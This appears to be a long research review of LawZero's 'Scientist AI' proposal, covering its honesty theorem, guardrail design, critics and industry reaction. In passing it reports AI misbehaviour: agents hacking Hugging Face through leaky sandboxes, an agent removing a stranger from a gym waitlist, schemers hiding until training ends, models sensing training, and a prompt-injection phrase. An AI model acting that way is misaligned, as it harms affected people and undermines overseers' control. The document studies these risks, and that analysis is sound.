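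Together these replies refute the claim that a system must act itself to learn about causes, but they leave Scientist AI at a practical disadvantage in speed and cost. Waiting for a person's approval adds little delay to a farming trial that takes a season, but a software agent might run thousands of tests in the time a person takes to approve one. LawZero could narrow the gap by letting the system run its own experiments, but Bengio acknowledged in the interview that this enters "the realm of agentic systems", which brings back the problem of turning a predictor into an agent.

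The critic also argued in one note that, without feedback from the world, the system's errors should grow as the world changes. Bengio answered that developers would retrain the system on new observations or add them to its input, and that it could use the methods companies are developing for continual learning. Consequence invariance allows this as long as the observations enter as ordinary data in a later training run. Developers could measure how quickly accuracy declines between runs.

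### Forecasting a world without the forecaster

In the notes, the critic also objected to the 2025 remedy for self-fulfilling predictions, which is to ask the system what would happen if its answer had no effect. The critic argued that people want forecasts so that they can act on them, and that once they do, the forecasts will no longer describe the real world. The critic added that a world without the system would differ in subtler ways too, because its chips, electricity and researchers would go to other projects.

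That subtler difference is mostly avoidable. The 2025 paper suggests asking about a world where someone deletes the answer immediately, and that world can still contain the chips and the researchers. However, ignoring how readers react to the answer can make it much less accurate. Suppose a tunnel has a 90% chance of a traffic jam tomorrow if nobody publishes a forecast. Drivers who hear a warning take another route, so each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the real chance by 0.6 points. If the system publishes 90%, the real chance falls to 36%.

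The July 2026 paper instead proposes making publication part of the question, as in the election example, and finding a forecast that stays correct after people have seen it. In the tunnel example that forecast is about 56%, because publishing it makes the real chance about 56%. If several forecasts pass this test, software outside the predictor chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. If none passes, the software can publish the one that comes closest.

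This answers the conceptual objection, since the system no longer has to assume it has no influence. But calculating the 56% requires knowing how drivers respond to forecasts, and before release there are no data on how they respond to this forecaster. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Only experiments can show whether what the system learns from these cases applies to real markets or elections.

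### Vague questions and ambiguous words

The 2025 paper promises a "unique correct probability" for every query. According to the notes, one may not exist when a question is underspecified or depends on missing data. Missing data are not really a problem for the definition, because the probability is meant to summarise what the available evidence supports, and even thin evidence supports a particular number.

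Vague questions are a bigger problem. "Will the economy do well next year?" could mean that output grows by at least 2%, that unemployment falls, or that wages rise faster than prices. If the system assigns these readings a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the intended one, and the outcomes they describe a 70%, 40% and 50% chance of happening, its overall answer is the weighted average, 57%. Nobody could check that figure against events without first deciding what the question meant.

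Averaging over readings can be useful for a guardrail, because even one reading that forbids an action raises the estimated risk. Bengio and colleagues want the system to have what they call semantic coverage, which requires that it not confidently rule out the intended meaning unless the data justify it. They limit their claims to statements with a definite truth value and do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth.

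One critic's notes call natural language too messy and ambiguous for well-defined queries. The other critic's essay says that researchers have tried for decades to build a formal language that maps onto reality, and that the task may be impossible. The proposal allows both but relies on natural language for most subjects, so the worry about ambiguity is more relevant.

The most serious version of this objection is that Scientist AI might learn the wrong meaning of "true". It would learn the factual form mainly from mathematics, programming and the sciences, and would then have to apply it to psychology or politics. In mathematics, what is true and what experts accept are nearly always the same. A system that had learned "true" to mean "accepted by experts" would therefore do well on theorems but report the prevailing opinion about politics as fact.

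Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said he could imagine the factual form either carrying over well to such subjects or "completely falling apart". Bengio expected that if it failed, the system would be unsure and give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be relatively safe, but a system that had learned the wrong meaning of "true" could be confidently wrong.

LawZero argues against this outcome on the grounds that one consistent meaning, used across paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims, explains the data more compactly than a meaning that shifts between subjects. This is plausible, but "what experts accept" is also a fairly compact idea. Bengio and colleagues describe their claims about meaning as assumptions to test in any real implementation. They suggest comparing answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", and checking whether an answer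 changes when a tester rephrases or translates the question. Tests on questions where expert opinion later proved wrong would be especially informative, provided the training data stopped before the correction.

### Training that stops short of the optimum

The proposal's guarantees hold exactly only if training is perfect. One of the notes raises the question of how anyone would know that training had reached the best solution rather than a very different one that scores almost as well.

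The Scientist AI proposal partly answers this objection with a check that ordinary training lacks. Its training objective would equal zero only when every answer matched the ideal Bayesian one, so a score above zero would show that something was still wrong. But developers can compute the score only on the questions and theories that training has sampled. The 2025 paper compares the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Someone who has never visited a mountain range may map everywhere else accurately and not notice the gap.

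The July 2026 paper calls a system overconfident when, for example, it gives a probability of 97% and the ideal answer is 85%. The paper proves that such cases become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the system's answers converge on the ideal ones for the questions people will ask, which is much of what the critic doubts. The result also concerns averages. If one answer in 10,000 is overconfident, a guardrail that checks a million actions a day will give about 100 overconfident answers.

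To manage this, Bengio's group proposes that the system estimate its own error. In the hospital example, where the limit is 1%, the guardrail should then refuse an update with an estimated risk of 0.4% if the error range reaches 2%. This reduces the danger from errors the system can detect but leads to more refusals. It helps less with theories the system has never evaluated.

The critic also worried that a system trained on examples it generated itself would learn accidental patterns in them or miss messy features of the real world. If the world model wrongly represents worms as a cause of good harvests, a million simulated fields will repeat the mistake. More computing power brings the answers closer to what the world model implies, but correcting the model requires real observations. Developers can test for such errors by comparing the model's forecasts with outcomes they kept out of the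 training data.

### A guardrail weaker than the agent it checks

Accuracy matters most when Scientist AI serves as a guardrail that judges another AI's actions. According to the notes, an agent more capable than the guardrail could probably mislead it about the purpose of an action. An average error rate is a poor measure of reliability here, because a capable agent may choose exactly the actions that the guardrail misjudges.

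Bengio largely agrees. The 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. In the 2026 interview he said that a guardrail needs less computing power than a general system because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also called the "completely adversarial case" hopeless, since no guardrail will ever be perfect. His longer-term solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak points. That would not help with an agent that another company trained separately.

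The guardrail might need less computing power, because recognising harm can be easier than planning it. How much easier would have to be measured, and may differ between, say, financial fraud and an attack on a computer network. Wiblin argued that even a less intelligent monitor has some value if it was built differently from the agent, because it is less likely to share the agent's motives. The guardrail's usefulness still depends on how far it lags behind the best agents, and therefore on whether LawZero's method can compete.

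### Whether Scientist AI could keep up

The essayist expected Bengio's team to always lag behind laboratories that let their systems explore. A political argument in the notes is that no state or large company would want to stop at a non-agentic system. The critic thought an agreement like those the United States and the Soviet Union reached in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks was much less likely for AI, because nuclear weapons mostly sit in reserve, while a very capable AI would enrich its owner for as long as the owner controlled it. The critic also noted that people had proposed oracles before and that others had seen more money and power in building agents.

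Bengio disputes the premise that making an AI safer would make it less capable. He told 80,000 Hours that he expected Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model trained with the same data and computing power. One reason he gave is that its explanations would consist of separate statements, each with its own probability, so a weak step would show up in the result. He also argued that a system that understands causes copes better with change, because surface patterns in data shift when the world changes, while the underlying mechanisms, such as the laws of physics, stay the same.

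Theoretical work supports the link between causal knowledge and robustness. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent able to make good decisions under a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model, regardless of its training or architecture. *General agents contain world models* (2025) draws on that result to suggest that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. But this does not favour Bengio's method in particular. A rival's agent that copes well with changed conditions must also have learned a causal model, perhaps through reinforcement learning, and the theorem does not show which kind of training does this most efficiently.

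The 2025 paper also contains some evidence against Bengio's expectation. It acknowledges that methods built on an explicit world model have dominated in games, where the programmers supply the rules, but have generally been less successful when the system has to learn the model. It suggests that this is because earlier world models were not rich enough and the methods for reasoning with them were immature. The Scientist AI programme relies on both improving.

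Bengio and colleagues argue in their July 2026 paper that Scientist AI could at least keep the abilities of language models. A user could in principle ask for the probability that each possible word comes next in an unfinished sentence, which would recover ordinary next-word prediction. The researchers describe this as an engineering requirement that they have not verified in practice. Recovering next-word prediction would not give the system practical skill. Wiblin recalled that earlier models had extensive knowledge but struggled to navigate a web page until developers trained them much more. Bengio replied that Scientist AI could learn such skills from recorded attempts, including those of other systems.

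Wiblin also doubted the claim that Scientist AI would be more capable, because companies would surely be investing more in it if that were true. Bengio answered that the companies did not really understand the approach, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. He said they lacked the attention for it more than the money.

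Wiblin's argument has some force, since these companies have the staff and computing power to try unusual ideas. But it shows at most that the advantage was not obvious to them in early 2026. A company might also avoid a better method because it fears falling behind while testing it. Wiblin suggested that a company already behind might have more reason to try it, and Bengio found this plausible. The companies have been able to read the mathematics since July 2026, so that part of Bengio's explanation applies less to what they do now.

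An experiment could largely settle the dispute over ability, and LawZero plans comparisons of this kind. Researchers would train a Scientist AI and a standard model of the same size on the same underlying data, with the same computing power, and test both under conditions that differ from training. They would also have to give the standard model its usual reinforcement learning, because the critics' claim is about systems that explore. A win for Scientist AI at small scale would be encouraging, though the ranking could change in larger models. Such a win would not resolve the political worry, because a company that wants an AI to carry out work may still prefer a less accurate agent to a more accurate predictor.

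## LawZero's mathematical reply and the experiments it proposes

On 2 July 2026 LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, its fullest answer so far to the worry that a system trained only to predict could still develop goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor's probabilities would be accurate, and that training would be very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through its answers. The proof of the main theorem is short and valid, but the case for safety depends mostly on the theorem's assumptions. By early December 2026 LawZero did not appear to have published any test of those assumptions on a trained system.

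### What the predictor learns to match

As in the earlier designs, training pushes the predictor towards the ideal Bayesian probability for each question. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives that probability regardless of the effects of reporting it. An honest answer can therefore be wrong, and in the earthworm example 65% is the honest answer even if worms turn out to do nothing for the harvest. The paper sets out what the training score must achieve but does not specify a particular formula.

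Contextualization becomes a formal rule that every training record must be either a factual observation or a communication act (who said what, when and where). In doubtful cases, the developers record a communication act. Every record can then serve as evidence under Bayes' rule, because each is true as written.

Suppose a predictor gives a water pump a 50% probability of being safe, then reads the manufacturer's statement that it is safe. If manufacturers write this about 95% of safe pumps and 90% of unsafe ones, the statement raises the probability only to 51%. If the statement instead comes from an independent laboratory that writes it about 95% of safe pumps but only 10% of unsafe ones, the probability rises from 50% to 90%.

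Another rule keeps the system from learning only what people tend to write. Whenever the generator (now called the Explainer) explains why someone wrote "the pump is safe", it must list as one possible cause that the pump is actually safe, and the predictor must give that a probability. The predictor therefore practices on factual questions even in subjects where the records contain only opinions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the proven theorems and program outputs matter less for their content than for teaching the system wording that people can later use to ask it about the world.

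Bengio and colleagues also expect some protection against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides a command such as "ignore previous instructions" in a document that an AI will read. Scientist AI would record the command as something a person wrote. An attacker might still corrupt the program that labels the records.

### Consequence invariance

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces flattery and unintended goals in today's assistants to companies rewarding them in training for pleasing people. Consequence invariance is meant to remove such rewards by requiring that nothing in training favour a predictor because of what its answers cause, or because of what anyone expects or wants them to cause.

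The ban covers the training score, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. Suppose a laboratory trains a network only on old data, saves 20 versions, releases each to a group of users for a month, and keeps the one whose forecasts came true most often. This selects for effects on the world, because a version that makes self-fulfilling forecasts has an advantage. To comply, the laboratory would have to choose between versions using the old data.

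The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, and a guardrail depends on those answers. Training may penalise the predictor for wrongly predicting an action's effects, but not for the effects of its own answers.

A ban stated in words might miss a signal that nobody noticed, so the paper adds a mathematical version. It considers ways of relabelling the future that leave the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for tomorrow's toss of a fair coin. The paper proves that the ideal probabilities stay the same under every such relabelling, and it requires the training process to treat both labellings alike.

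One of the paper's examples shows what this rules out. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the chance of a step to the right, and any figure from 25% to 75% becomes the real chance, so accuracy does not restrain its choice within that range. To steer the counter to +10, it would publish 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. That means publishing 75% at both −5 and +5. An invariant predictor cannot do this, because swapping left and right turns −5 into +5, so if it publishes 75% at −5 it must publish 25% at +5.

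However, steering to zero passes the test because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist among the questions people can ask, which they have not analysed. The exact relation between the verbal ban and the mathematical version is also unsettled.

The requirement applies to the training process, since any half-trained network will break some symmetries by accident. Under it, training cannot prefer a network that steers to +10 over its mirror image that steers to −10. Both could still be common, though, and the theorem is about how rare such networks are.

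### The theorem

The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the odds of that event by more than a set amount. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the event by more than a limit set for the whole deployment, compared with never answering.

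The theorem sorts networks into narrow bands by training score and uses two numbers:

- R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band at the start, when the network's internal settings are random.
- C is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

At every step of training, it then holds that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

As an invented example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, because a limit that holds in every band also holds for the average over the bands. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is "algebraic" once the reader accepts a limit on C, and acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice.

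They argue that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous networks only by coincidence. R should also be small, they argue, because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, which few networks would happen to make.

Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a more intuitive version, saying the system would be astronomically unlikely to do any harm that a randomly initialised network could not do except by incredible luck. But R is a share within each band, and the bands that matter in the end contain networks that predict extremely well. Chance could in principle produce such a network, but it would be nothing like a typical random one, which can do almost nothing and so makes the comparison sound very strong. The paper acknowledges that it needs this stronger claim, but supports it with an argument about structure, not a proof.

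The appendix gives a weaker result for readers who doubt the limit on C. If training brings the predictor close enough to the ideal probabilities, the system will be about as safe as an ideal predictor behind the same guardrail. This result does not cover the period before training reaches that point. It also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate even with ideal probabilities. Someone would have to check that separately, because many small risks that the guardrail allows individually can add up to a large one.

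### Ten errors, independent or not

A simplified case illustrates the claim that serious harm requires coordinated dishonesty. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail wrongly approves ten separate steps, each with a 1% chance of wrong approval. If the errors are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20. Bengio and colleagues give a larger example, in which a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 people over 100 critical turns of conversation with each. At 1% per error, the chance of all 10,000 errors is 1 in 10^20,000.

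These figures don't hold if the errors are correlated. Suppose one network in 1,000 has learned a concept of harm that leaves out gradual harm, and therefore makes all ten errors together. Each error can still have a 1% chance on its own, but the chance of all ten is now at least 1 in 1,000, which is 10^17 times higher than before.

The paper states directly after the chatbot example that it does not assume errors are independent. R is by definition the share of networks that produce the whole harmful pattern, whatever links their errors, so networks with a shared flaw already count towards it. This definition keeps the theorem valid when errors are linked, but it also means the theorem gives no reason to think R is small.

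An appendix tries to supply one from geometry. It treats a network's errors as a direction in a space with an enormous number of dimensions, of which only a few matter for a particular harm. If there are 10,000 dimensions and ten of them matter, a random direction puts on average 0.1% of its squared length into those ten. The chance that it puts in 1% or more is below 1 in 10^16. (The formula printed in the paper gives less than 1 in 10^30, which is too low, apparently because two terms are in the wrong order. The chance still shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.)

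Real networks may not err in random directions. They generalise by reusing the same internal features for many questions, so a flaw in one feature can affect all of those questions. The appendix includes correction terms for this, but harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie along directions that barely affect the training score. The paper also requires a minimum share of safety questions in training, so that a flaw shared across questions about harm would worsen the score. That should help with flaws that the chosen questions expose. The size of R for any real kind of harm is still a conjecture.

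### How the earlier objections fare

The table sets the main objections from critics against the parts of the paper that bear on them.

| Objection | What the paper offers | Where this leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Training may create goals by accident | Consequence invariance and the limit on C | Answered if the limit holds and R is small |
| Several sets of answers may fit the data | One ideal probability per question | Answered for an ideal predictor only |
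| Forecasts can fulfil themselves | Questions that include publication, with inspectable software choosing among the answers | Answered in principle |
| A predictor may learn scheming from people | Contextualization and explanations that people can inspect | Partly answered |
| "True" may come to mean "what experts accept" | An assumption that factual meaning carries over between subjects | Open until tested |
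| Passive records cannot settle every causal question | Honest uncertainty, with outside software gathering data | Answered for honesty, open for speed and cost |
| Several predictors may influence one another | Left to future work | Standing |
| A stronger agent may fool the guardrail | Outside the theorem | Standing |
| Users can build an agent around the predictor | Guardrails and inspectable software, outside the theorem | Standing |
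| The system may be less capable | An argument that it could keep a language model's abilities | Open until tested |

The remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts depends on the predictor correctly judging what would happen if it gave different answers. Fornasiere and colleagues called this an open problem in March 2026. Consequence invariance also constrains only the developer, so it does not address the market pressure that Hudson described.

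Scheming is harder to rule out. A commenter paraphrasing the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argued that the model that best fits past data is itself likely to be goal-seeking, because goal-seeking systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner of this kind would have to either reveal itself in the system's explanations or give a coordinated set of wrong answers, which the training score penalises. They concede that beliefs the network cannot put into words might stay hidden. This is part of the known problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally represents as true when its training data mostly show what people would say. They solve it only in part and argue that their safety case does not need a full solution.

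The penalty also works only on questions that come up in training, so it would miss a schemer that waits for training to end. A study listed on LawZero's *Research* page offers some evidence that networks might be able to tell when they are in training. The researchers took language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and either masked some of their internal activity, as one common training technique does, or added random noise to it. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. The study did not show that any model used this ability to deceive, but the researchers raised the possibility of a "training awareness" signal.

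### What the guarantee leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their theorem, along with isolated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such mistakes can be grave even without coordination. For example, a guardrail with little data on a new virus could wrongly approve the one experiment that releases it. The theorem also does not cover the safety of larger agents built on the predictor.

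The theorem is also limited because it measures danger by the ideal predictor's estimates. If the records contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the ideal predictor will assign a low probability to it poisoning anyone, and a network that gives the same estimate will count as safe. The paper acknowledges this and treats data quality as a separate question.

Training also has to start from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model (continuing its training on new data) loses the guarantee. The theorem helps explain why, since R describes randomly initialised networks. An existing language model has already learned to imitate people and may have picked up goals from them, so one can't simply assume that dangerous networks are rare among its close variants.

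This affects LawZero's first product, because the early guardrail is supposed to adapt an existing model. Bengio said in the interview that the mathematics probably would not apply to such a "scrappy" system, but that the system would probably be fine as a guardrail. The claim in LawZero's press release that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" is harder to support. More accurate probabilities should make a guardrail safer, but a cautious guardrail will still refuse some harmless requests.

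### From predictor to agent

LawZero now intends to build an agent that chooses its actions by using the predictor to estimate how well each would serve the user's goal and a safety goal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin recalled that critics had objected to the proposal because this same procedure made it too easy to turn an oracle into an agent. Bengio confirmed that LawZero meant to do something like it while preserving the predictor's safety.

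The plan concedes the critics' point that it is easy to build an agent this way, and Bengio now relies on this. He also accepted in the interview that the world is demanding agents, which is close to the political objection that few buyers would settle for a predictor.

The plan partly addresses concerns about safety. Raymond D worried about agency that appears by accident inside a network. In LawZero's design, the goal would be in ordinary software, where an engineer could read, change or delete it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe such an arrangement, in which the scaffold makes the plans and the predictor checks each proposed action. This check is similar to the guardrail's check of the hospital update, but it estimates the likely benefits as well as the harms.

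Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one of several protections, alongside restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent cannot detect. In one of their cases, an Australian user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the top of the list. A good predictor might have flagged the harm to that person, but a booking system that checked permissions would have prevented it without any AI.

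The theorem does not extend to the agent. It relies on training not selecting for harmful patterns of error, but an agent searches through actions, and that search can find errors that training did not select for. Suppose the agent compares 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and the predictor misses the harm in 1% of the harmful ones. On average, one plan in the 10,000 will be both harmful and undetected. If that plan is a shortcut that looks more effective than every legitimate plan, the agent will choose it.

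As a remedy, Bengio proposes using the predictor's estimates of its own error and training the agent and guardrail together, as a single network that answers two kinds of question. He told 80,000 Hours that the agent would have the same kind of guarantee as the predictor. The July paper does not establish this. Joint training needs a separate argument, because the paper warns that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design removes.

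The change of plan also complicates an earlier safeguard. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested barring the public from asking how agents would behave, for example what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. This would block the simple loop that keeps asking what an agent would do next, but not Bengio's method, which asks about the effects of an action and never mentions an agent. Those questions would have to go through the harm filter.

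### The two planned tests

Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on contextualized data with the new objective. It would compare each model's honesty and capability with those of an existing open model of the same size trained on the same underlying data. In the second, it would use the new objective and data to fine-tune a larger existing model, preferably one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. If the method works, scores on tests of deception should improve steadily as fine-tuning continues, while capability stays level.

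Each test makes up for a weakness in the other. The small models would come closer to meeting the theory's conditions, but they might be too weak to sustain a deception, so a good honesty score would be little evidence about a superhuman system. The larger models could deceive more competently, though the guarantee would not apply to them.

LawZero has run into a problem with measuring capability. Bengio said that most of the open models his team tried lost points on standard benchmarks after slight fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in score might therefore have nothing to do with Scientist AI. To check, LawZero could fine-tune a second copy of the same model on ordinary text for the same length of time and compare the two.

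Neither test measures R or C. For that, Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starts, grouping them into narrow bands by training score, and having testers search each band for dangerous networks. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because the claim concerns events too rare to show up in any practical sample. They also propose a related check of whether anything available to the training procedure, such as the size of its corrections to the network, predicts which networks are dangerous. If so, C could be large.

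No results from either planned test appear to have been public by early December 2026. LawZero's *Research* page listed none in late November, but this is weak evidence because the page also omitted the July paper. No independent check or rebuttal of the proof seems to have appeared either, and there is no easy-to-find published correction of the error in the appendix formula.

In the closest outside work, *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked whether ordinary language models already have a kind of consistency that LawZero's objective is supposed to train. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and a certain report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. It should then give the report a 78% chance overall, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If it answers 85% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

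Potash put such questions to seven models in separate conversations, so that no model could see its earlier answers. On the 90 items that tested this rule, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the combined ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning was not associated with better consistency.

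The result reduces one possible advantage of Scientist AI, because the best conventional models come close to this kind of consistency on short problems without special training. It does not show that these models are honest, since a model could misstate all the related probabilities consistently. But in every model, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors. LawZero could use the same measure in its own comparisons, including on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

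## What AI companies and technology optimists have said and done

Frontier AI companies have said very little publicly about Scientist AI. As of early December 2026, nobody speaking for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the Canadian company Cohere appears to have published an assessment of the design. No prominent accelerationists, people who want AI built faster and with few limits, appear to have published one either, though some scorn AI safety work in general.

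The best-known public rejection comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded his own company, AMI Labs, so his view does not represent Meta's position.

### LeCun's case for giving AI goals

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal. A third-party blog page, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), reproduces a post in which LeCun replied, "I completely disagree with the whole premise." He did not think a system could do anything useful without an objective. He recommended giving AI systems goals and building them so that they can do nothing except pursue those goals within safety limits.

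LeCun calls this objective-driven AI, and he promoted it two years earlier in a Harvard lecture of the same name (LeCun, 2024). For example, a hospital delivery robot might have the goal of reaching the pharmacy quickly and a safety limit of staying at least a metre from people. It would predict where each possible route leads, discard any route that breaks the limit, and take the fastest of the rest. If the design works, the robot cannot trade safety for speed.

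Whether LeCun's objection counts against Scientist AI depends on what "objective" means. If it means any score that developers use in training, Scientist AI has one, because training pushes it towards the right probabilities. If it means a preference about the world, a weather model is a counterexample, because it is useful without preferring sunshine to rain. LeCun's point is stronger for systems that have to act, because someone or something has to supply a goal, such as staying dry when rain is forecast.

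LawZero accepts this in its current plan. It wants to build an agent with a user goal and a safety goal, and that agent is much more like the delivery robot than the February exchange suggests.

The two men also agree that today's language models are unsafe, and both blame imitation of people. LeCun thinks the models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate whoever wrote their training text. Bengio thinks that imitating people passes on their goals, including the wish to survive. A model that resists being replaced would pose the same problem for engineers under either view, although LeCun could say that it is copying what a person would write, and Bengio could say that copying this well enough amounts to having the goal.

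A harder disagreement is over how to write the safety limit. LeCun's robot must obey its limit, but only as the designers have expressed it. If its cameras do not recognise a patient under a blanket as a person, it can pass within a few centimetres and still comply. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, in matters involving people, nobody can write a formula that equals 1 whenever harm occurs and 0 otherwise. He was criticising other research on provably safe AI, but the argument also applies to LeCun's constraints. Bengio would instead ask the predictor, in ordinary language, for the probability of harm. The predictor could also overlook the patient, but an unclear shape under a blanket is supposed to raise its estimate of the risk.

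### Disagreement about the risks

LeCun also rejects the fears that led Bengio to propose Scientist AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", and said that company leaders who warn of extinction frighten the public and damage their own industry.

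His reasons are more substantial than the insults. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he described an AI takeover as science fiction, according to Park Ji-eun's report for the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026). He argued that:

- Current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated.
- Developers can fine-tune language models so that they do not give dangerous answers.
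- AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly.
- With proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

This fits what he had said in Delhi. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* records that he described AI as an amplifier of human intelligence and said human-level AI was still years away. His argument is weakest in its exception for software, because an AI can break into a computer network without understanding the physical world, and the most serious incidents of 2026 were of that kind.

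In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that agents in such incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the companies for building leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called the incidents totally preventable. In his September post on misbehaving agents, Bengio blamed how companies train their models and argued that a different training method and effective governance could correct the problem.

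Both explanations can be true. A sound sandbox would have stopped the attack regardless of why the agents attempted it. But if the agents were following instructions, they did so in a way nobody wanted, as Bengio's group expects of systems trained to achieve results. That would also be a problem for objective-driven AI, which relies on people stating goals and limits completely enough that a system can safely do exactly what it is asked.

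In an older exchange that Parlons Futur reproduces, LeCun also argued that if a dangerous AI did appear, people could build a second AI with the same resources and the sole purpose of disabling it. He compared the second AI to a virus, which can kill a person without being able to predict what that person will do. Elliot Olds replied with the standard worry that power and survival help with almost any goal. That worry applies to the second AI too, since it would have a goal. Bengio's guardrail is also a second AI used against the first, but it is meant to avoid this problem by having no goals.

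The leaders of the frontier companies do not share LeCun's confidence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling it "absurd" to race ahead at all costs once one takes the stakes seriously. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier companies. They included Pachocki and Amodei, and 533 of them worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Disbelief in the risks, which may explain why LeCun sees no need for Scientist AI, therefore cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have not adopted it.

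### The "doom and gloom" complaint in Canada

Some people in Canada's AI industry object to Bengio's warnings for commercial reasons. Patriquin (2025) interviewed several of them for *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, published in The Logic, a business news site. Nicole Janssen, a co-founder of the consultancy AltaML, sits with Bengio on the federal government's AI advisory council. She argued that frightening talk from him and Hinton has kept Canadians from learning about AI, which has made businesses slower to use it.

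Benjamin Bergen, then the outgoing president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, said that people without optimism about the future should not work in technology. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, valued the two men's commitment but wondered whether other people should lead discussion of other aspects of innovation.

Patriquin himself accused Bengio of exaggerating. In April 2023 he had heard Bengio say that chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years. More than two years later, this had not happened, and Patriquin thought that exaggeration does more harm when it comes from a Turing Award winner. Bengio answered that scientists have a duty to warn the public about serious risks, and that safety makes AI trustworthy and reliable, which the industry needs in order to grow.

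A 2025 KPMG survey ranked Canada behind all but a handful of countries in AI training and literacy. The survey does not show that Bengio's warnings are the cause, and Patriquin himself left open whether it was a coincidence. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), KPMG Canada's head of AI research, Andrew Forde, later gave a different explanation. He said companies hold back because nobody can see how the models work or vouch for them as an engineer vouches for a bridge. Major insurers have also balked at covering losses caused by AI. If Forde is right, a working guardrail would help Canadian businesses adopt AI. None of the people who complained of doom and gloom is quoted on Scientist AI itself.

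### More capable agents and no public adopter

The companies have meanwhile kept building agents. The evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, on an earlier set of tasks. METR's tasks are largely software, so the results provide little evidence about LeCun's doubts concerning the physical world.

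METR estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold in a year. This matters for LawZero because its guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. In May, Bengio expected building and demonstrating the system to take a year or two. If the trend held for two years, agents would be able to complete tasks about 100 times as long.

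No company appears to have tested, licensed or funded Scientist AI. When LawZero launched, The Decoder named philanthropies and a private donor as its first backers. LawZero's researchers have experimented with open models, but anyone can download those without an agreement with the companies that made them.

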